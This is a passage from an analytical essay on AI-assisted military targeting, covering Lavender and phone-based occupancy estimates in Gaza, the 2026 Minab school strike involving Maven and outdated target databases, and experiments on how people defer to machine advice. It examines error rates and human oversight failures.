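The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. The magazine describes the test in one place as measuring affiliation with Hamas and in another as measuring membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so people could be affiliated with it without being fighters. If the checkers passed 15 police officers or rescue workers in every 100 people as affiliated, adding them to the 10 counted as errors would give an error rate of 25 per cent by the stricter standard.

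The 90 per cent accuracy found in the sample applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew it, and officers moved that threshold. A senior officer identified by the magazine as B. said that superiors shouted for more targets and that "in a day without targets" they attacked at a lower threshold. People just below the old threshold resemble known militants less closely, so a larger share of them will usually be civilians. For example, at 90 per cent accuracy, a list of 20,000 people would contain 2,000 errors. If officers lowered the threshold to add 17,000 names, and 40 per cent of those were wrong, the full list of 37,000 would contain 8,800 errors, or about 24 per cent. Officers could still quote the earlier 90 per cent, and nothing about an individual name would reveal the change. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to produce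 "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

Civilians far outnumber militants in Gaza, as friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles for the Patriot crews, so small changes in the false alarm rate also greatly change the number of civilians wrongly marked. If the system wrongly marked 3,700 of roughly 2.27 million civilians, its false alarm rate would be only 0.16 per cent. If displacement and changed phones raised that rate to 0.5 per cent, the system would wrongly mark about 11,000 civilians.

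None of these figures is a count of people killed. The magazine's sources disagree about how many of the listed people the air force attacked. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza.

### From a name to a house

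To strike a listed person, an officer then had to find him. According to the magazine's sources, officers copied names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which tracked thousands of phones at once and sent an alert when a marked person entered the family home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its technical details.

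The alert depends on the target having his phone with him and still being where it was last located. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Human Rights Watch adds that neither cell tower signals nor a phone's satellite positioning is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

Delays before strikes made this worse. One source told +972 Magazine about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Kingsley reports a similar seven-hour gap before a November 2023 strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The strike killed two women, and the money changer survived because he had left.

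Errors at these stages compound, and the sample of names could not have measured errors at the later stages. If 90 per cent of listed people were militants, 90 per cent of those militants still had the phone linked to them, and 80 per cent of that group were still at home when the bomb fell, a militant would be present at only about 65 per cent of strikes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8).

### Estimating who is left from their phones

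Before a strike, officers also had to estimate how many civilians it might kill. International law requires them to judge whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Intelligence staff in earlier wars spent considerable time finding out who was in a house, but 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team that staff in this war routinely used a simple model.

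The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each from tower signals and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels. If activity in a sector had halved, the model inferred that half the residents had left. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate, so a house with ten prewar residents counted as five people. In simplified form:

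estimated occupants = prewar residents × (phones detected now ÷ phones detected before the war)

The prewar numbers may already have been out of date. Human Rights Watch found that population figures in the data the military had apparently published by accident were consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not definitely establish what the military used the data for.

The formula works if a phone disappears from the network only when its owner has left the sector. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, or roughly 450 for every 1,000 people. The table below uses the example of a sector with 1,000 prewar residents, of whom 600 have stayed. The percentages for charging, towers and losses are invented, and nobody leaves the sector between one row and the next.

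| Condition of the phones and network | Phones detected | Residents the tool reports as remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All phones charged, all towers working | 270 | 60% |
| 60% of phones charged | 162 | 36% |
| The same, with half of the charged phones in reach of a working tower | 81 | 18% |
| The same, with one phone in five lost or broken | 65 | 14% |

On the military's colour-coded map, green meant that no more than 20 per cent of a sector's residents remained, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). The sector in the table therefore turns green in the third row with 600 people still in it. It would also be green if 820 of the 1,000 residents had really left. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had a similar problem with missing IFF replies.

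Power and communications outages were common in Gaza. Israel cut its power lines to the territory, and Gaza's only power station stopped working. About three weeks into the war, the telecom company Paltel reported "complete disruption" of internet, mobile and landline services, according to NewsNation's *Israel steps up air and ground attacks in Gaza*. Stars and Stripes (2023) described another near-total blackout in early December, after which few people had the electricity to charge their phones.

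A total blackout is probably less dangerous than partial damage, because every sector would seem to empty at once and an officer should notice. Partial damage is harder to recognise because bombing both drives people out of a district and knocks out its towers, so a real evacuation and a broken network produce much the same pattern. The military may correct for outages in a way it has not described. Its reply to Kingsley's team did not address their questions about the model. In October 2023, an Israeli general conceded that the system was not perfect but said it gave officers the information they needed to decide.

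The estimate could determine whether a strike went ahead. An order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, a limit the military later changed several times. For a block of flats with 100 prewar residents, the first row's estimate of 60 people would be far over the original limit, but the third row's estimate of 18 would be under it, and an officer could approve the strike.

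Even a correct figure for the sector can be badly wrong for a house. Displaced people crowd together, and one source told +972 Magazine of a strike on a house where several families were hiding without the officers' knowledge. The tracking tool adds a problem of its own. Imagine ten houses with ten residents each. Eight households flee and two stay, so the model correctly finds that 80 per cent have left and assigns two people to every house. "Where's Daddy?" then sends an alert because a marked man has come home. The alert is more likely to come from one of the two occupied houses, where ten people live, than from an empty one. Each tool has done what its designers intended, but together they pick out the houses for which the average is most misleading. (The error runs the other way if the man's family has fled and he has come back alone.)

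Two American officials told Kingsley's team that officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned the Israelis, starting in November 2023, that the model's estimates were badly inaccurate. Israeli Air Force analysts also urged colleagues to check for civilians with more drone surveillance, but internal assessments recorded little or no action for at least several weeks.

Two anonymous intelligence sources said the method was still in use in May 2025. One of them told +972 Magazine that the whole area around him in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, appeared as green although many people were clearly living there. The magazine also learned of a strike on a school that killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were inside. The article included no reply from the military.

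### What an officer could check in twenty seconds

B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target Lavender marked, and handled dozens a day. He checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to the voice on the phone. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake.

That check can detect an error when a phone has passed to a wife or sister, but not when it has passed to a brother. It also can't detect that a policeman, a male rescue worker or a man with a militant's name has been wrongly marked. If ten of every 100 people are wrongly marked and nine of those ten are men, the check removes only one of the ten errors. In 20 seconds the officer also could not read the intelligence behind the rating, find out which features had raised it or learn who else was in the house. B. thought he added nothing "apart from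 being a stamp of approval".

Officers rushed largely because the list was so long. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so 100 officers could finish in an afternoon. Officers sometimes made a more careful check by tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. At an hour each, checking every name this way would take the same 100 officers 37 ten-hour days. Five officers told Kingsley's team that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day.

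The military says that an analyst must verify every target independently, but Elliott notes that it has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. Elliott also cites the military's own figure of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If about ten lawyers were on duty at a time, as Elliott estimates, each would have had some 17 minutes per target. This supports the general picture of haste but is weak evidence about Lavender, because those strikes came before the reported approval of its lists, and many probably hit places that analysts had vetted before the war. A former military lawyer who replied to the article objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with great caution.

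Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias in the use of these tools. In the practice B. describes, though, the army had told officers that they did not need to look for evidence that the machine was wrong, and they were not disregarding evidence they already had. Training them to be more sceptical would therefore have changed little unless the army had also given them more time and a different instruction.

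| Question | Lavender, by the officers' account | Phone-data tool |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A marked person and a phone to listen to | A coloured sector and an estimated number of occupants |
| What did the output depend on? | The training examples, the phone records and the threshold | Charged phones, working towers and prewar lists of residents |
| What had changed since testing? | The threshold, the definition of an operative and who held which phone | Power cuts, damaged towers and displaced families |
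| What could they have checked in time? | Whether the voice was a man's | The house itself, if a drone was free |
| Who else knew? | The team that knew whom the training data included | American officers and Israeli Air Force analysts |

### Could such tools protect civilians?

The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that targeting becomes more accurate the more effectively an army can combine information, and argued that its tools have if anything "minimised collateral damage". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, also accepts that faster and broader analysis may help commanders comply with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. Reporting on Gaza describes how careful surveillance gave officers detailed information about some targets. They hacked a phone to listen to the conversations around it,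 and could sometimes tell how many floors the person had climbed.

Combining sources helps much less when they share an origin, as the label and the database entry do in the courtyard example. If a target has given their phone away, its location, call history and registered owner can all mislead an analyst.

B. made a different case for the machine. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. His argument is serious, because nobody has published the error rate of Israeli analysts working without Lavender, and it could have been higher than 10 per cent. But the machine made a far longer list possible. If analysts got 20 per cent of 500 names wrong, they would put 100 people in danger by mistake, while a tool that got 10 per cent of 37,000 names wrong would endanger 3,700. RUSI's *The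 Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts more accurate, but argues that the evidence points to its use for speed.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things are going wrong, it is because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines are malfunctioning. He is right about much of this. Commanders chose the limit of 20 civilians and decided to pursue the lowest-ranking fighters, and those choices would have killed many more civilians than in earlier wars with any software. But the phone-data tool could mark an inhabited street as empty without malfunctioning.

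Testing the claim that the tools reduced civilian deaths requires a count of the dead. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military's reviews rarely tried to establish how many civilians a strike had killed, which made it almost impossible to test the model. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after an assassination to learn whether the target was dead and who had died with him. According to +972 Magazine, the army dropped this check to save time when the targets were junior militants whom Lavender had marked.

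## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian children are in class on Saturdays. An out-of-date record about the building seems to have misled American officers, much as records about people misled officers in Gaza who had little time to check them.

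Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, a local prosecutor lowered Iran's official death toll from 168 to 156. The revised count includes 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Higher figures still circulate. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. That figure may come from treating an early total of 168 deaths as the number of children.

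The missiles were almost certainly American. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and Just Security reports that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Cohen's sources say the first two stages of the US military's own damage assessment, finished within a week, also pointed to an American strike. President Donald Trump has said "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press.

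### The Maven Smart System

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan strikes on Iran. The system combines satellite pictures, radar, drone footage and intercepted signals, and uses image-recognition models like those Project Maven developed to pick out objects in the pictures. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

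Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain*, published in Artificial Bureaucracy, describes Maven using product demonstrations, conference talks and training material. It therefore shows how operators are meant to use the software, which may differ from what they did on the morning of the strike. Operators used to work across eight or nine separate systems and copy detections from one to another by hand. In Maven they see a map, or a board whose columns stand for the stages of targeting, and each target moves across the board from left to right. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The software then ranks the available combinations of weapon and aircraft or ship, and an officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, the resulting package goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution.

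Maven can also suggest targets, but the base in Minab had probably been on an American list for years. A fixed site like this one takes a longer route, and much of it lies outside Maven:

1. An analyst records the site's location and function in a target database, the official record of places and their military function. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, oversees it.
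2. Target developers use the record to propose a target. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps the resulting list, and military lawyers review it.
3. A senior officer approves the target for a strike list. If the record is too old, the database displays a warning.
4. Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they normally ask for image-recognition software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones.
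5. Planners match the target to a weapon, and an officer gives the final approval.

Former military leaders described the list and the late review to Albergotti (2026), who reported their account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The account of the third step comes from a CNN report of 7 July 2026, which Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* summarises. In this arrangement, the software that might detect a new wall runs only after a person has noticed something.

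The Army tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of targeting work that about 2,000 people had done for the whole theatre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or 72 seconds per decision for each of the 20 soldiers. Baker does not say how many of the soldiers' decisions were right.

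Baker suggests that nobody looked the school up on the internet because nobody could have done so at 1,000 decisions an hour. The actual pace was slower. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour across the whole force, and 13,000 in 38 days is about 14 an hour. The site had also been on file for years before the war, so the pace of the opening day cannot explain why nobody corrected the record earlier.

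### A base that became a school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In a satellite picture from 2013, the building and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. The American record still listed the building as part of the base. That may well have been accurate when somebody wrote it, but nobody updated the record after the building was separated from the base.

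Sources disagree about how the record described the site. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later reports, including Just Security's, say that outdated DIA coding classified the site as military. The target would have been approved under any of these labels, because none mentions children.

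At least one analyst had noticed the change. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staff. The people who developed the target did not know. According to Harici's summary of the CNN report, the analyst had noted the changes in a separate digital tool that was not connected to the official target database.

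In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst had voiced concerns in 2019 and that officials nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. CNN's sources say that the record was more than ten years old. Both accounts can be true if officials revalidated the target by confirming that the entry was still on file and in order, without looking at the site again.

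There is a precedent for that from the Kosovo war in 1999, when the CIA proposed a Yugoslav supply agency as a target. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. They picked a building 440 metres away, which was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved there, but the military's database of facilities did not include the move. Each review relied on the one before, so several approvals repeated a single mistake. Baker takes the case from Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who calls this "circular reporting". The Pentagon has not explained how its reviewers revalidated the site in Minab, so the parallel is a guess, but the same kind of error would explain both sets of reports.

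### An old database and its late replacement

The official target data came from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in each entry. Its replacement is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which uses AI to help analysts maintain the records. (Harici wrongly expands the acronym as "Mitigation and Analysis Reporting System".) The move to MARS was years behind schedule when the war began.

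Finishing MARS on time might not have saved the school. Both databases displayed warnings that the Iranian records needed updating before use, so MARS would have given commanders no better warning than the old database. It could have helped if it had included the analyst's note or automatically compared each record with recent satellite images. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson spoke only in general terms about how thorough the agency's analysts are, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

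The note shows what happens when nobody does the integrator's work. The analyst recorded a correct observation in a tool that stored it correctly, and the database correctly displayed an entry made years earlier. A tester who examined either the tool or the database alone would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to connect the two, or at least copy the note into the database, and the Pentagon has not said whose job that was.

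The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, which might have exposed the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date and were working on it. Hegseth then cut the office's staff, and the work stopped. He also cut CENTCOM's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one, according to CNN's sources. The Advocate reports that senior commanders had advised him against cutting the civilian protection programme.

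Bryant has an interest in showing that his old office mattered, and nobody can prove that its staff would have reached Minab in time. Still, a no-strike list is valuable because people can build it from sources other than the target database, such as maps and lists of schools. When a target also appears on the no-strike list, someone knows to check it. If the list is out of date, a target's absence from it means very little.

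### Why commanders set the warnings aside

Before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese-language summary of the same CNN report, Yuan (2026) adds that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. The analysts started with the targets that threatened American forces most directly, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left fixed sites for later and did not reach some of them, including the base in Minab.

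That order makes some sense, because a launcher can drive away within an hour and its recorded position soon becomes useless. A building stays where it is, so an old record of it looks safe, but the older the record, the more time there has been for the building's use to change. The analysts' order took account of the danger to American forces. An order based on the danger to civilians would have started with old records of buildings in towns.

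Senior commanders approved the strike lists anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said that the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If 5,000 fixed sites had old records and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each one with a recent satellite picture and a public map, checking them all would have taken about 830 hours, or four long days for a team of 20. The same team could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. A full revalidation takes far longer than ten minutes, so the analysts probably could not have updated everything. But a quick check might have been enough for this building, because Baker reports that the school was visible on Google Maps, and Albergotti reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

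### What they could not know and what they had been told

The target developers seem not to have known that the building was a school. They saw a record that described a military site, and the only note contradicting it was in a tool that did not feed their database. They could have found the school by searching, but nothing in the record gave them a reason to check this building in particular. They were in a similar position to the analyst in the courtyard example, whose screen did not show how old the database entry was.

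The commanders were in a different position because the databases showed that the records were old. A commander can fairly reply that the warning did not identify the school. It appeared on many records, most of which were presumably still right, and frequent warnings are easy to dismiss.

However, a commander can know that some records are wrong without knowing which ones. If one in 200 sites with a ten-year-old record has since become a school, a clinic or a block of flats, someone who approves 400 such sites should expect two of them to be civilian buildings. That is enough to justify ordering a check of all 400, or leaving them off the list until somebody has time to check them.

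Waiting a day to hit a missile launcher might have led to American deaths. The argument against delay is weaker for a fixed base, since most of it would still have been there a week later, although a commander might have wanted to hit any boats before they left. Nobody has published the reasons the commanders gave at the time, if they gave any.

Operators' poor understanding of their tools therefore explains only part of what happened at Minab. It fits the target developers fairly well. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders overrode a correct automated warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. More training in how databases work would probably not have changed their decision, because they were short of time and their superiors wanted targets. A rule that stopped officers from approving out-of-date records might have changed it.

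| Question | Target developers and reviewers | Commanders who approved the lists |
|---|---|---|
| What did they see? | A record that described a military site | A list of targets, with warnings that many records were out of date |
| What did the output depend on? | Entries typed by hand and revalidated without the analyst's note | The same entries, and the time analysts had to recheck them |
| What had changed since someone gathered the data? | A fence, a separate entrance and a school behind it | The same, and the loss of most of the civilian-harm staff |
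| What could they have checked in time? | A recent satellite picture or a public map | Little in person, but they could have ordered a check or held the site back |
| Who else knew? | The analyst who had identified the school | The analysts who knew which records they had not updated |

### Did people or AI cause the strike?

In the first weeks, members of Congress and journalists asked whether Claude, the language model from the American company Anthropic, had picked the school. Albergotti's sources said in March that it had not. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists for missing both the changes in the satellite pictures and the public information about the school. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system.

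Baker also thinks that Claude is a distraction. Palantir added language models to its products in late 2024, years after the core system was working. The models summarise documents and answer queries, but do not detect targets or match weapons to them. But Baker does criticise Maven for removing the slow steps, such as meetings and disputes between staffs, at which somebody might have doubted the target.

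Bloomberg reported in September 2026 on the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Officials familiar with the inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

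Most of these accounts fit together. Albergotti's sources say the error came from a record that people had failed to correct. Palantir's statement is compatible with that, because software that displays a wrong record exactly as received has not malfunctioned. Heavy reliance on AI doesn't require a malfunction either, because it is a fault in how people used the software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly describes AI as part of a "sociotechnical targeting infrastructure" that can amplify existing failures.

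The accounts conflict on whether the strike would have happened without AI. Earlier mistakes suggest it could have. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in 1999 without Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two other American strikes, one on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

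The best argument on the other side is that a staff that processes more targets will approve more wrong ones even if its error rate stays the same, as with Lavender's long list in Gaza. If planners had been able to handle only a hundred targets on the first day, a low-priority base in Minab might have waited for a later list, and perhaps for an updated record. But commanders could have used the time Maven saved to check targets, and they apparently used it to strike more of them.

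Baker also has some evidence that a slower pace prevents mistakes. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 air war found that British officers, who led some shifts in the operations centre, reconsidered risks more methodically than their American colleagues. The shifts they led had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. But the British worked under stricter rules and may have approved fewer or easier strikes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pace from that of the rules. It does show that a force can work more slowly during a war.

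Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, takes a position between these two. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. This seems the most plausible reading of Minab. The false assumption came from people and an old database, and an organisation using AI to move quickly gave itself few chances to challenge it. How much the AI contributed depends on who relied on which output and what they would have done without it, and the evidence for that, if it exists, is in the inquiry's files.

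### The inquiry that the Pentagon has not released

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. In March it had announced an independent investigation led by an officer from outside CENTCOM. The officer submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. A US official told Cohen that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Hegseth said the inquiry would take "as long as necessary", according to ProPublica. By contrast, AP notes that the Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and gave details in less than a month.

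Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Kaine gave Hegseth until 14 August to answer seven questions, including how an analyst formally reports a concern about a target and what happens to the target afterwards.

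The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, but by early July commanders had not ordered the third stage for Minab. The first two stages establish what the weapon hit. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the satellite pictures and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. The US official said that the independent investigation replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources disagreed and said that the Pentagon was in "damage control". A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

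Meanwhile, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources thought that commanders who were still striking Iran could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake. In Gaza, too, the army dropped the checks that would have shown who had died. Lewis considers the failure to assess the results of strikes a bigger risk than the choice between human and machine decisions, because without those assessments a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

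The secrecy also limits what outsiders can conclude. Most of the account of the databases and the warnings comes from a few anonymous people. Commanders and those who maintain the records have an interest in blaming each other. The evidence that the record was out of date is strong, since AP, CNN and the Washington Post each reported it from their own sources and satellite pictures show the change on the ground. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed the warnings is weaker, because it comes from a single CNN investigation with three sources.

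### Using AI to check the targets

Few changes to targeting procedure are public. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed connecting the separate systems and having software check every target against public services such as Google Maps, then flag any mismatch for a person to review. The Pentagon then announced an initiative in agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, which The Decoder describes as a move in the same direction. The Pentagon is also considering whether to restore part of the civilian-harm programme, according to The Advocate.

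An automatic comparison of this kind could do a lot of good even if most of its flags were wrong. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 fixed targets have become schools or clinics, and that the software catches 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It raises 18 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its flags are right. A Patriot battery with that record would endanger every friendly aircraft in range, but here an analyst could check each flag in perhaps ten minutes. Four analysts could check all 218 in about nine hours, whereas checking every target would take them more than 400 hours each.

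The software would still miss two of the 20 buildings. If reviewers came to treat unflagged targets as verified, they might stop looking at them, and the two missed buildings would be harder to catch than before. Someone would have to keep checking a random sample of unflagged targets to find out how many the software misses.

The comparison would also have to draw on outside sources, such as public maps, and on notes like the one from 2019. A language model that summarised only the Pentagon's file on Minab would most likely have repeated that the site was a military base.

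Finally, a flag helps only if it can stop a strike. The *Gettysburg*'s missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives the correct encrypted reply, whatever the ship's crew believes. The target databases displayed warnings, but senior officers could still approve the targets. The Pentagon could require a named analyst to resolve each flag before anyone can approve the target. Requiring this for every old record at the start of a war, when there are thousands, would be impractical because commanders would soon find a way around the rule. With a couple of hundred flags, the delay would be short enough for them to accept.

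## Experiments on how people use a machine's advice

Accidents show that operators sometimes follow a wrong output and sometimes ignore a right one, but not how often, because few people record the outputs that caused no trouble. Experimenters can count both mistakes. They usually ask people to make a judgement, show them advice that may be right or wrong, and then let them change their answer.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

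In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In five practice rounds, they learned at once whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most of these, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The screen described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

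People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, while those who know a lot have learned when to doubt it.

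However, the advice was right only about half the time, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, but not whether relying on it made their answers more accurate. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

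The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. Following random advice does not make someone who is guessing any less accurate.

### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier participants who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

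The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets followed roughly 8 per cent of the wrong advice they received and the civilians roughly 18 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it would have helped. (They cite the *Vincennes* as an example, but Aegis never labelled Flight 655 an airliner, so the ship's crew had no such advice to reject.) They report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a right answer has not rejected the advice. Four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easy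 rounds with it, close to the 516 they count.

The finding about wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but the two surveys were three years apart, and people were not assigned to West Point at random.

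Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described on screen as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Paying attention to test results is a good habit for an officer, but it brought no benefit here because the adviser was wrong just as often with that description as without it.

Cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months still often changed their answers to a moral dilemma after it advised them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) paired 62 US cadets with a robot or a human assistant in a command simulation, then gave them a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then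 gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured the assistant's influence but not whether its advice led cadets into error. Some cadets might also have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, set a harder task. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures in turn, for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture returned without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided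 whether to fire a missile.

| | 135 students | 423 online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The volunteers were mostly right at first, so a robot that disagreed with them at random was mostly wrong, and their accuracy ended up below 50 per cent. The robot disagreed in only half of the 12 rounds, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the volunteers.

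The robot's appearance had little effect on how much people deferred to it. Students deferred to a projected robot as much as to one in the room, and volunteers reversed 65 per cent of their answers even when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box.

These reversal rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 23 per cent in Horowitz and Kahn's study, because that figure also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and participants had little reason to change their minds. If the adviser disagreed in about half the rounds, participants gave way in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

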